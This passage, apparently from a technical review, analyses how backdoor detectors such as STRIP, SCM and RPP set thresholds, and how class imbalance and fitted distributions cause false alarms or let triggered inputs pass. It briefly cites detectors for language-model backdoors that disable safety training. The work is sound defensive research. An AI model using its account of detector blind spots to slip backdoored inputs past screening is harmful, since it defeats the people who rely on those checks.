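| 8 | 0.004 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.18 bits |

A lead of 4 therefore looks quite uncertain with ten classes and nearly certain with two. In practice, though, the number of classes predicts clean scores poorly. STRIP-ViTA's results for different tasks include ten-class classifiers of consumer complaints about financial products and of spoken digits:

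| Task | Classes | Network | Accuracy on clean inputs | Boundary for 1% false alarms | Boundary as share of maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words from both classes | 2 | recurrent | 85.0% | 0.137 bits | 13.7% |
| Consumer complaints | 10 | recurrent | 78.8% | 0.426 bits | 12.8% |
| Consumer complaints | 10 | convolutional | 79.5% | 0.370 bits | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 20-layer | 90.8% | 0.252 bits | 7.6% |
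| Spoken digits, raw sound | 10 | convolutional | 86.6% | 0.036 bits | 1.1% |
| Spoken digits, as spectrograms | 10 | convolutional | 96.6% | 0.018 bits | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 20-layer | 96.2% | 0.083 bits | 1.5% |

Among the text classifiers, the boundary rises roughly in proportion to the maximum. This pattern does not hold across different kinds of data. The spoken-digit classifiers have ten classes, but their lowest clean scores are well below those of the two-class review classifier. The traffic-sign classifier has the highest maximum and one of the lowest boundaries. In the original STRIP tests, clean handwritten digits also scored far lower on average than CIFAR-10 photographs, although both datasets have ten classes.

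The more accurate classifiers in the table mostly have lower boundaries. This may be because easier tasks give the top logit a larger lead over the others, which persists when the input is disturbed. The raw-sound classifier is an exception, with a very low boundary for its accuracy. The detector disturbs each kind of data differently, replacing words in text but adding recordings together in audio, so the table can't separate the effect of the task from that of the disturbance.

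More classes do not guarantee good detection either. The consumer complaints task has ten classes, which allows a higher maximum entropy, but STRIP-ViTA still missed 19.6% of triggered inputs on the recurrent network at 1% false alarms. On the convolutional network, it missed 6.1%. A small number of classes limits how high clean scores can go, but whether they come near that limit depends on the network, the data and the disturbance.

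### Class imbalance

Some training sets contain many more examples of one class than of others. When a blend contains no information about its class, a well-calibrated classifier outputs the class frequencies of its training data. With ten equally common classes, this gives the maximum entropy of 3.32 bits. If one class is 100 times as common as each of the other nine, it gets 92% of the probability, and the entropy is only 0.67 bits. If it is 200 times as common, the entropy is 0.39 bits. Strong blending can therefore push predictions towards the common class instead of making them uncertain, and an overconfident network's entropy could easily fall below 0.28 bits.

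The held-out pictures can add to this if they have the same imbalance as the training data. At a ratio of 100, about 92% of the overlays for a picture of the common class would then also belong to that class.

*RPP* tested several detectors under these conditions. In its MNIST experiment, the digit 0 was the common class, the other nine digits were equally rare, and the backdoor sent images of the rare digits to class 0. One detector, SCALE-UP, measures the consistency of predicted labels instead of entropy. Its false-alarm rate was 17.5% at a ratio of 2, 56.8% at 10 and 84.3% at 100, but at 200 it flagged almost nothing. The table gives these results next to those on CIFAR-10 for the same type of attack. Brackets show the share of triggered images that each detector caught.

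| Imbalance ratio | SCALE-UP on MNIST | SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10 | STRIP on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reported | 19.3% (100%) | 10.3% (98.5%) |
| 2 | 17.5% (98.9%) | 44.0% (95.8%) | 18.9% (90.2%) |
| 10 | 56.8% (100%) | 84.3% (95.9%) | 19.7% (63.4%) |
| 100 | 84.3% (100%) | 45.3% (90.7%) | 22.4% (49.5%) |
| 200 | 0.2% (0.1%) | 54.1% (67.3%) | 20.1% (18.6%) |

*RPP* attributes SCALE-UP's false alarms to a bias towards the common class, which makes predictions on clean images consistent as well. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the bias directly. On MNIST, the false-alarm rates at imbalance ratios of 2, 10 and 100 are close to the common class's share of the training data, which is 18%, 53% and 92%. If the screened images had the same imbalance, a detector that flagged nearly every clean 0 and few other digits would produce roughly these rates. This is a guess, because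 the paper does not report false alarms by class, and the CIFAR-10 rates do not follow the same pattern.

Bias towards the common class can't explain the result at a ratio of 200 on MNIST, because the bias should be stronger there and cause more false alarms. Two other detectors in the same test, which work on quite different principles, also flagged almost nothing at that ratio, so the cause may lie in the trained network or the test setup rather than in SCALE-UP. *RPP* also does not specify whether these figures come from the version of SCALE-UP that adjusts for each predicted class.

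STRIP's false alarm rate, by contrast, nearly doubles between balanced data and an imbalance ratio of 2, then stays at about 20% as the imbalance grows. The average over all ten attacks in the CIFAR-10 tests rises less, from 16.6% on balanced data to 20.4% at a ratio of 2, and is 19.2% at 200. The share of triggered images that STRIP catches falls much further. In the test shown in the table, it flagged clean images slightly more often than triggered ones at a ratio of 200.

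*RPP* explains STRIP's results by saying that clean images of rare classes naturally have low entropy, which makes entropy thresholds unreliable, but it again does not report the entropies. If this were the main effect, false alarms should keep rising with the imbalance, unless the threshold falls along with the entropy of clean images. A lower threshold would let more triggered images through. More did get through, but that may also be because triggered images had higher entropy on these networks.

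The paper's own detector provides more direct evidence that imbalance makes predictions on clean inputs more stable. It adds random noise to an image and uses the average change in the output probabilities as its score. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the threshold it derived from clean images was about 0.5 for balanced data and about 0.001 at a ratio of 200. At that ratio, the strongest imbalance, the probabilities for the most stable clean images hardly changed. The score doesn't measure certainty, since a prediction that stays at 60/40 under noise is stable but has high entropy. Still, a network that always gives the common class nearly all the probability would have both a low score and low entropy.

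*RPP* created the imbalance by removing images from the rare classes, so these experiments also changed the amount of training data. If the common class in CIFAR-10 keeps all its 5,000 images, a ratio of 200 leaves 25 in each of the other nine classes. A network can easily memorise so few examples, so some of the stability could come from the shortage of rare-class data rather than the imbalance itself.

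## How a single threshold produces false alarms and misses

STRIP compares every input with the same entropy threshold, whatever class the classifier predicts. *SpeechGuard* (2026) adapts STRIP to speech recognition and still uses a single threshold, which it estimates from the scores of clean recordings. If clean inputs of one class score lower than the rest, most false alarms will come from that class. The low scores also lower the threshold, so more triggered inputs go undetected.

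### A worked example

Take an invented classifier with ten equally common classes. In nine of them, the entropy scores of clean inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 bits and a standard deviation of 0.2. In the tenth, the classifier stays confident under blending, and clean scores have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A defender who knew these distributions exactly and wanted 1% false alarms would look for the threshold $t$ that solves

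$$0.9\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-1.0}{0.2}\right)+0.1\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-0.4}{0.1}\right)=0.01$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The answer is about 0.271 bits. That is 3.6 standard deviations below the mean of the nine ordinary classes, and only about one in 7,500 of their clean inputs scores so low. It is only 1.3 standard deviations below the mean of the low-entropy class, and 9.9% of that class falls under it. Out of 10,000 clean inputs, the detector flags about 99 of the 1,000 in the low-entropy class and one of the other 9,000.

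The overall false-alarm rate is the 1% that the defender chose, but only while the classes stay equally common. If the low-entropy class grows to half of all inputs, the rate rises to about 4.9%, even though the classifier and the images within each class are the same. If that class disappears, the rate drops to about 0.01%, and the threshold is much lower than it needs to be.

*IDEA*, the defence for agents that operate software, uses a different score but has the same weakness, because it raises false alarms only on unusual clean steps. On the harder tests, about 5% of clean steps are unusual and it flags one in seven of them, so its overall false alarm rate is about 0.7%. If half of all steps were unusual, the rate would be about 7%. The paper reports alarm rates between 0.5% and 0.9% under six harmless changes to the inputs, but none of these changes altered the share of unusual steps.

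A triggered input that scores 0.3 bits passes because it is above the threshold of 0.271. For the nine ordinary classes alone, a 1% false-alarm rate would put the threshold at 0.535, and the detector would catch this input. The low-entropy class therefore lowers the threshold enough to let some triggered inputs through, even when it supplies only a tenth of the traffic.

If triggered inputs have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the detector misses 61% of them at a threshold of 0.271 and fewer than 1% at 0.535. But raising the pooled threshold to 0.535 would flag 91% of clean inputs in the low-entropy class. The AUROC in this example is 0.975, which most readers would take as a sign of a good detector.

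### Fitting a normal curve

STRIP sets its threshold at a percentile of one fitted normal curve instead of solving the equation above. In the example, the pooled scores have a mean of 0.94 bits. Their variance is the average variance within the classes, 0.037, plus the variance of the class means, 0.0324, so the standard deviation is 0.263. The threshold for a nominal 1% false-alarm rate is $0.94 - 2.33 \times 0.263$, or about 0.327 bits.

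| Threshold | False alarms in the low-entropy class | In the other nine | Overall | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.271 (true 1% point of all clean scores) | 9.9% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 61% |
| 0.327 (normal fit, nominal 1%) | 23% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 39% |
| 0.535 (1% point of the nine ordinary classes) | 91% | 1.0% | 10% | 0.9% |

The fitted threshold produces more than twice as many false alarms as the defender chose, but the error reverses at very strict settings. A nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 9.2% and 0.5% becomes 0.84%, but 0.1% becomes 0.03%. The real distribution has a bump around 0.4 bits that the single curve smooths over, and below the bump the real scores fall off faster than the curve does. A defender who chose a very low false-alarm rate would get even fewer false alarms than intended, but would miss more triggered inputs.

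Gao and colleagues justify the normal curve by the shape of their histograms. But a histogram mostly shows where the bulk of the scores lies, and the threshold depends on the few lowest. A low-entropy class with a tenth of the inputs would be easy to spot, but a group with 1% of the inputs would add only 20 scores to a sample of 2,000. If that group had the same mean of 0.4 and standard deviation of 0.1, and all other inputs scored like the nine ordinary classes, the normal fit would put the threshold at 0.51 bits. The overall false-alarm rate would be a tolerable 1.6%, but the detector would flag 86% of the small group.

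The lowest published clean scores on CIFAR-10 are no lower than the fitted curve predicts. With the small trigger, the curve predicts a minimum of about −0.05 bits among 2,000 clean scores, and the actual minimum was 0.029. With the large trigger, it predicts about 0.06, and the actual minimum was 0.092. These two minimums only weakly support the fit, because they can't rule out an excess of clean scores higher up, near the 1% point.

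A threshold calculated from a normal distribution can also be negative, even though entropy cannot. For handwritten digits with the square trigger, clean scores had a mean of 0.196 bits and a standard deviation of 0.074. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% puts the threshold 3.29 standard deviations below the mean, at −0.048 bits, so the detector flags nothing and misses every triggered input. Gao and colleagues noticed this and left the setting out of their evaluation.

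By the same calculation, the boundary for these digits reaches zero at a target rate of about 0.4%, so users cannot set a stricter rate for STRIP on that classifier. On traffic signs, a 0.05% target gives a boundary of about −0.095 bits. The same target gives about −0.02 bits for the small trigger on CIFAR-10, which is close enough to zero that rounding in the published mean and standard deviation could change the sign.

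### The lowest and highest clean scores

BackdoorBench's version of STRIP flags inputs that score outside the range of the clean scores, so it assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution. The lower bound also appears in the original paper, where Gao and colleagues remark that using the lowest clean score as the threshold would have produced no false alarms or misses on traffic signs.

The rule controls false alarms well. Suppose the calibration set contains $n$ clean inputs and the next clean input comes from the same distribution. Each of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely to be the lowest, so the new input falls below the lower limit with probability $1/(n+1)$. It exceeds the upper limit with the same probability. The total false-alarm rate is therefore about 2% with 100 calibration inputs and about 0.2% with 1,000.

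The detector misses more triggered inputs as the defender collects more clean data, because the lowest calibration score alone sets the lower limit. In the invented example, 100 calibration inputs include about ten from the low-entropy class, and the lowest of these will be around 0.25 bits. With that limit, the detector misses about 70% of triggered inputs. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the limit falls to around 0.15 bits and the detector misses 93%. With 10,000, the limit falls to around 0.08 bits and it misses about 99%.

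How much this matters in practice depends on the gap between the clean and triggered scores. With the small opaque trigger on CIFAR-10, the gap was wide, and setting the threshold at the lowest clean score in the calibration set would have worked better than the fitted boundary. With the Hello Kitty trigger, the lowest clean score (0.0035) was so close to the highest triggered score (0.0024) that one clean picture scoring 0.002 in the calibration set would have lowered the threshold below the score of at least one triggered picture. With the small trigger at 80% transparency, the clean and triggered scores overlapped, and the minimum rule would have missed at least one triggered picture that the fitted boundary caught.

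The rule is also fragile if the calibration set is not clean. One triggered picture, scoring near zero, moves the lower limit to near zero. The same picture among 2,000 CIFAR-10 scores would lower the normal-fit boundary by only about 0.002 bits.

Other rules become the minimum rule when the defender wants a very low false-alarm rate from a small sample. On its harder tests, *IDEA* has 246 to 359 calibration steps, of which about 5% are unusual enough to matter. At a target false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the threshold depends on one or two scores, so the paper claims detection only at 1%.

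### An interval around a mean

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and assigns a class to each box. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) plant backdoors whose trigger makes the detector report an object that isn't there, change the class of a nearby object or of all objects in the picture, or miss an object. Their defence, Detector Cleanse, applies STRIP's procedure to each predicted box, using 100 patches from clean pictures as overlays. It flags the whole picture if any box's score is outside the interval from $m-\Delta$ to $m+\Delta$.

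The interval needs an upper bound because the vanishing attack raises entropy. A trigger that hides a person lowers the probability of "person" without making another class certain. The other attacks should produce low entropy, as in image classification.

The weak point of the rule is the word "any". Suppose each clean box has a 1% chance of falling outside the interval and the boxes in a picture are independent. The chance of a false alarm on a clean picture with ten boxes is

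$$1-(1-0.01)^{10}\approx 0.096$$

or 9.6%. With two boxes it is 2%, and with thirty it is 26%, so crowded scenes attract most of the false alarms. Boxes in one picture share a camera and lighting and often a class, so they are probably not independent, and the true figures for crowded scenes would then be somewhat lower.

A wider interval brings the false-alarm rate back down. For a clean picture with ten boxes to raise a false alarm only 1% of the time, each box can fall outside the interval only about 0.1% of the time. Chan and colleagues fitted a normal curve to the clean box scores, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15. On that curve, the interval would have to run from about 0.06 to 1.04, and the detector would miss any triggered box that scored within it.

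The test of the defence used 500 clean and 500 triggered images, with $m$ set to 0.51 and three values of $\Delta$. The table lists the published false alarms, then misses.

| Attack | $\Delta$ = 0.25 | $\Delta$ = 0.30 | $\Delta$ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents an object | 9.8%; 2.7% | 4.9%; 4.1% | 2.4%; 6.3% |
| Changes a nearby object's class | 10.1%; 4.9% | 5.2%; 6.2% | 2.3%; 7.5% |
| Makes an object vanish | 10.2%; 6.3% | 5.0%; 7.7% | 2.4%; 9.0% |

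The real rates are probably twice as high. For each of these results, the published accuracy, false alarms and misses add up to 100%, which suggests that the last two are shares of all 1,000 pictures. If so, the detector flagged about 20%, 10% and 5% of clean pictures at the three settings, since only half the pictures were clean. The fitted curve implies that a single clean box falls outside the interval 10.7%, 5.3% and 2.4% of the time, which also gives about 20%, 10% and 5% for a picture with two independent boxes.

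Averaging over the boxes would remove the many chances for error, but one suspicious box among many ordinary ones then has little effect on the average. Chan and colleagues tried this with STRIP, and at a 5% false-alarm rate it missed at least 30% of triggered pictures for each of the four attacks.

Later results for Detector Cleanse are much worse. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it against seven attacks on several object detectors and datasets, and its average AUROC was about 0.63 to 0.66. No choice of $m$ and $\Delta$ would fix an AUROC that low, because the problem is the score itself. They also object that the method relies on knowing the attacker's goal.

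Their own detector blends different backgrounds into a picture and measures how much the confidence in each object varies. Low variation is the warning sign. They found that confidence in some clean objects, such as stop signs, also stays steady against any background, probably because their uniform colour and shape are so easy to learn. These objects are like the low-entropy class in the invented example, although this detector measures variation in confidence rather than entropy. The score for the whole picture is the lowest score among its objects, so one stop sign would make a clean street scene look suspicious. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare each suspicious object with a reference picture of its class and discard the objects that resemble their reference before taking the lowest score.

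### A fixed fraction of the data

*DLP* screens training data without setting an entropy threshold. By default, it treats the lowest-scoring 1% of examples as poisoned, so it flags examples even in a clean dataset. In the invented example, it would flag the clean inputs below 0.271 bits, about 99% of which would belong to the low-entropy class. *DLP* selects the examples it treats as most trustworthy from each class separately, but it selects suspects from the whole dataset, so the suspects can be concentrated in one class.

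How many clean examples the rule selects depends on how many images the attacker poisoned, which the defender does not know. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so selecting 1% gives 500 suspects. If the attacker poisoned 5,000 images, all 500 suspects could be poisoned, but if the attacker poisoned 50, at least 450 suspects are clean. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) argues that a suitable threshold for training data depends on the poisoning rate, the type of attack and the dataset, and that it is almost impossible to set one without some prior knowledge of these. Two older defences, SPECTRE and Spectral Signatures, assume that the defender knows an upper bound on the poisoning rate.

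*DLP* limits the damage by keeping the images it flags in the dataset. It first trains the network to do badly on them, which removes the backdoor, and then retrains on the whole dataset while ignoring most of the labels. When 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, flagging 1% of the images cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.24%. Flagging 10% gave a similar rate of 0.28%, but flagging only 0.1%, or 50 images, left it at 34%.

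In these tests the attacker always poisoned at least 10% of the data and the defender never set aside more than 10%, so there were always enough poisoned examples to fill the portion set aside. Untampered datasets are the harder case, and the results on them are reassuring. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.0% with *DLP* and 93.3% with ordinary training. On a subset of ImageNet, it was 93.3% with *DLP* and 93.8% with ordinary training.

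Those figures are averages over all classes, so a loss in one small group would barely affect them. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured such a loss for another defence, which removes suspected poison from the training data. In one experiment, accuracy on the lowest-accuracy group was 55% when the defence kept minority examples and 41% when it removed them along with the poison. That defence removes examples that are hard to learn, while *DLP* targets easy ones, so different groups would lose accuracy. It is therefore unknown whether a low-entropy class loses accuracy under *DLP*.

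A fixed fraction causes a different problem when the defender uses it to judge a whole model. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) adapts STRIP to flag a model if more than 5% of held-out samples have entropy below the 5th percentile of clean scores. If the held-out samples are also clean and come from the same distribution, about 5% will fall below that percentile on average. The share would exceed 5% by chance roughly half the time, and the rule would then flag a model without a backdoor. The cutoff would need to be far enough above 5% to allow for this variation.

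### Comparisons of threshold rules

The supplement to *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) isolates the effect of the decision rule by keeping the score of its detector, TeCo, fixed and varying the rule. TeCo corrupts an image in 15 ways, such as blur, fog and compression, and finds the severity at which each corruption changes the predicted label. Its score is the standard deviation of these severities, and a high score suggests that the image contains a trigger. The table shows average accuracy on test sets with roughly equal numbers of clean and triggered images, so guessing would give about 50%.

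| Threshold for TeCo | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of 1 clean image | 90% | 86% |
| Mean score of 50 clean images | 91% | 89% |
| One threshold for all attacks, averaged from the best for each | 86% | 82% |
| Fixed at 1 | 79% | 79% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 78% | 78% |

Estimating the threshold from a few clean images raised accuracy by about ten percentage points over a fixed threshold of 1. The paper describes the two as performing similarly, which seems generous. On convolutional networks, the fixed threshold's accuracy ranged from 92% for traffic signs to 65% for Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class photograph collection on which the estimated threshold reached 96%.

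The mean clean score works as a threshold for TeCo only because of how its scores are distributed. If clean scores were spread evenly around their mean, the rule would flag half of all clean images, and accuracy could not exceed about 75%. Most clean images must therefore score below the mean. Entropy scores are distributed differently, so in the invented example, flagging everything below the mean of 0.94 bits would produce 44% false alarms.

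The supplement also reports a test of STRIP with one threshold for seven attacks. This threshold was the average of the thresholds that gave the best F1 score for each attack. F1 combines the share of triggered images caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A real defender could not calculate this threshold, because doing so requires triggered images. The next table compares the resulting accuracy with STRIP's accuracy when each attack had its own best threshold, as calculated from the published error rates.

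| Dataset | Convolutional, own threshold | Convolutional, shared | Transformer, own threshold | Transformer, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 62% | 58% | 59% |
| GTSRB | 72% | 70% | 71% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66% | 59% | 69% | 63% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72% | 67% | 71% | 69% |
| ImageNet200 | 84% | 81% | 70% | 67% |

STRIP did about four points worse on average with convolutional networks, and six with transformers, when it used one threshold across attacks. The worst case was traffic signs with a transformer, where STRIP fell to chance. But most of its errors remained even with a separate threshold for every attack. On CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, the best threshold for three of the seven attacks flagged every image, clean or triggered. That happens when the score barely distinguishes the two groups, because flagging everything at least catches all the triggered images.

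A newer comparison also finds that no rule wins outright. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) looks for training images whose labels an attacker has changed, using a score other than entropy. Its fixed rule caught 91.3% of the changed labels when the attack involved trucks and deer, but only 67.7% when it involved dogs and cats. For dogs and cats, it also tried Otsu's method, which splits a histogram into two groups, and thresholds from 1,000 trusted clean images:

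| Rule, for dogs and cats | Changed labels caught | Images deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 67.7% | 2,728 |
| Otsu's method | 95.7% | 5,917 |
| Trusted set, 5% false alarms | 81.9% | not reported |
| Trusted set, 2% false alarms | 38.8% | not reported |

The published F1 scores imply that about three quarters of the images deleted by Otsu's method had correct labels, compared with a little over 60% for the fixed rule. The trusted set lets the defender choose the false-alarm rate, but lowering it from 5% to 2% more than halves the share of changed labels caught, so many images with changed labels must score close to clean ones.

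When the scores of clean and triggered inputs are far apart, almost any rule for setting the threshold works. *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which studies backdoors that switch off a language model's safety training, set its threshold at the 95th percentile of about 100 clean scores. The false alarm rate was between 5% and 8%, and the detector caught at least 99% of triggered inputs. In *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, detection at a 5% false alarm rate was already high after calibration on a few dozen clean examples, and adding more did not improve it.

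Some detectors work with a threshold calibrated on a different attack. *HalluProbe* (2026), a detector for models that process images and text, calibrated its threshold on one attack and applied it to others with only small changes in accuracy. The paper suggests that the exact threshold matters little because the detector's scores for backdoored and clean models are distinct enough. *BaDExpert* (2023) found that the best threshold may differ between models and attacks, but that one fixed value on CIFAR-10 kept every attack's success rate below 20% and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most five points.

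## Thresholds taken from the distribution of clean scores

A defender can take the threshold directly from the sorted clean scores instead of fitting a curve to them. With 2,000 clean scores and a 1% false-alarm target, the threshold is the 20th lowest score, an empirical percentile. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so a cluster of low-entropy inputs does not distort the threshold. In the invented ten-class example, the 20th lowest score would usually be close to the true 1% point of 0.271 bits, whereas the normal fit gave 0.327 bits.

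With a small sample, the exact definition of the percentile matters. A new clean input scores below the $k$-th lowest of $n$ calibration scores with probability $k/(n+1)$. If a defender with 100 scores takes the lowest as the first percentile, the false-alarm rate is about 1%. Many statistics programs interpolate between neighbouring scores instead, and a common formula puts the first percentile almost at the second-lowest score, which gives a rate of nearly 2% instead of the 1% target. A conformal threshold avoids this by choosing the rank so that the average rate can't exceed the target.

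### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that control error rates by comparing ranks. For a detector that treats low scores as suspicious, it gives an input with score $s$ the p-value

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i : s_i\le s\}}{n+1}$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the calibration scores and $\#$ counts how many of them are at or below $s$. The detector flags the input if $p$ is no greater than the target false-alarm rate $\alpha$. With 2,000 calibration scores, an input that has 15 of them at or below its own score gets $p = 16/2001$, or 0.8%, so a 1% detector flags it. With 25 at or below, $p$ is 1.3% and the input passes.

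The proof that this limits false alarms is short. Suppose the new input is clean and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that all orderings of the $n+1$ inputs are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. Give each of the $n+1$ scores a rank, which is the number of scores at or below it, itself included. The new input's rank is then $(n+1)p$. At most $k$ scores can have a rank of $k$ or less, because the highest of them has all the others at or below it. The new input is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its rank is $k$ or less with probability at most $k/(n+1)$. Setting $k=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down, gives

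$$P(p\le\alpha)\le\frac{\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

With $n$ clean inputs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a detector with a 1% target needs at least 99 clean inputs to flag anything. A 5% target needs at least 19, a 0.5% target 199 and a 0.1% target 999.

A detector with a conformal threshold would still flag the clean CIFAR-10 photograph that scored 0.029 bits. That score was the lowest of 2,000, so if the other 1,999 formed the calibration set, the photograph's p-value would be 0.05%, which is below a 1% target.

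The guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over all clean inputs. A detector could flag every input from a class that makes up 1% of the traffic and still have an overall rate of 1%. In the invented example, the low-entropy class has a false-alarm rate of about 10% at the correct overall threshold.

Exchangeability also requires the calibration inputs to be scored in the same way as the test inputs, with the same number of blends and the same pool of overlays. The calibration inputs should not come from the classifier's training set, because a network's predictions tend to have lower entropy on images it has memorised. Those low scores would set the threshold too low, causing fewer false alarms than intended but more misses. Exchangeability also fails if class frequencies differ between the calibration and test inputs, as in the invented example.

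A few triggered images in the calibration set do less harm here than when the threshold is the lowest score. Suppose that triggered images always score below clean ones and that the threshold is the 20th lowest of 2,000 scores. With up to 20 triggered images in the set, the detector still catches at least 95% of new ones. With 40 it catches about half, and with 200 about a tenth. If the threshold were the lowest score, a single triggered image would halve the share caught.

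### A guarantee for one calibration set

The bound of $\alpha$ applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over the calibration sets the defender might draw. With any one set, the threshold is fixed, and the true false-alarm rate may be above or below the target. For scores without ties, this rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$, a result by Vladimir Vovk that *RPP* uses. With a 1% target, the true rate exceeds 2% for about one in seven sets of 99 calibration inputs and about one in 200 sets of 999.

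Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (2023), offer a guarantee for the particular calibration set in use. Their framework accepts any score and treats high values as suspicious, so a defender with an entropy score would reverse the sign. In terms of low scores, the defender chooses a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$ and computes a safety margin:

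$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The threshold is set so that a share $\alpha-\varepsilon$ of the calibration scores lies below it. The true false-alarm rate is then at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees, with that probability, that the share of calibration scores below any point is within $\varepsilon$ of the true share, so the true share below the threshold is at most $(\alpha-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon=\alpha$.

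The margin is large relative to the low false-alarm rates a defender is likely to want. Xian and colleagues use 1,000 calibration inputs by default, which gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points for $\delta$ = 5%. A defender who wants at most 5% false alarms then flags only the most suspicious 0.7% of calibration scores. For a 1% target, the guarantee needs more than 18,000 clean inputs. If the margin exceeds the target, Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the most extreme calibration score, and the guarantee does not cover that choice.

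The inequality is conservative mainly because it bounds the error at every point of the distribution, while the detector uses only one. With the beta distribution, 299 clean inputs are enough for the same 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% when the threshold is the lowest score, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. With 1,000 inputs and a 5% target, the threshold can be about the 39th lowest score instead of the seventh.

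The measured false-alarm rates closely followed the theoretical bound in tests with ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, each repeated ten times. The plots cover target rates from 0 to 100%, so they show little detail near 1%.

### The most powerful rule and its substitute

Xian and colleagues point out that a conformal threshold, like any threshold set from clean scores alone, can't limit misses without some assumption about triggered inputs. If triggered and clean inputs had the same distribution of scores, a detector that flags 1% of clean inputs would also flag 1% of triggered ones.

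They therefore ask which score catches the most triggered inputs at a given false-alarm rate, and answer it for a simplified case. Clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, and the trigger is a fixed vector $v$ of known length that the attacker adds to the input. The trigger that most reliably pushes inputs across the boundary points straight along the classifier's weight vector. A defender who has the classifier can thus work out the trigger. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, the best score compares how probable an input $z$ is with and without the trigger:

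$$s(z)\propto\exp\!\left(z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-(z-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-v)\right)$$

Multiplying out the exponent leaves $2v^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ and a constant, so the rule ranks inputs by their position along a single direction.

The owner of a deep network knows neither distribution and has no formula for the trigger. Xian and colleagues instead measure how far an input lies from the average clean input, using the features computed just before the network's final layer. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 inputs is unstable when there are hundreds of features, so they mix it with a multiple of the identity matrix. They call the result the shrunk-covariance Mahalanobis score, or SCM.

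SCM keeps the part of the exponent that measures distance from the clean average but drops the part that involves the trigger, so the optimality result does not apply to it. Suppose a trigger shifts inputs by three standard deviations in one direction. At a 1% false alarm rate, the optimal rule catches 75% of the triggered inputs. A distance score with the exact covariance catches 66% if there is only one feature, but about 2% if the shift is in one of 512 independent features, because ordinary variation in the other 511 hides it. ResNet-18, the network in the main image tests, has 512 features in that layer. For SCM to work as well as it did, the trigger must have moved those features by much more than three standard deviations.

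| Attack | CIFAR-10, STRIP | CIFAR-10, SCM | Traffic signs, STRIP | Traffic signs, SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Blended (faint picture over the image) | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive Patch (built to hide in the features) | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Average over all ten attacks | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

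The figures are AUROC values, which don't depend on a threshold, so a conformal threshold on STRIP's entropy would not have changed its results. Xian and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 300% over STRIP on adaptive attacks, but the largest gain over STRIP in these results is from 0.33 to 0.87, or about 160%. Unlike STRIP, SCM needs access to the network's internal features. On film reviews, SCM clearly beat STRIP but did worse than two simpler feature-based scores against one of the two attacks.

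SCM estimates the clean average and covariance from the same inputs that set the threshold, so those inputs tend to lie closer to the average than new clean inputs do. That would cause extra false alarms. Xian and colleagues choose the amount of shrinkage so that a statistical test finds no difference between the scores of inputs used for the estimate and those of held-out inputs. However, a test on a few hundred inputs can miss a small difference. Using separate inputs for the estimate and the threshold would remove the problem.

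### RPP: stability under noise

*RPP* applies a conformal threshold to training data. The defender first trains a preliminary model on the suspect dataset, then adds Gaussian noise to each image and measures how much the output probabilities change. If $p(x)$ is the probability vector for image $x$ and $e_1,\dots,e_J$ are random noise patterns, the score is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_i\left|p_i(x)-p_i(x+e_j)\right|$$

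The score is the largest change in any class's probability for each noisy copy, averaged over the copies. Three copies were enough in the tests. A low score is suspicious.

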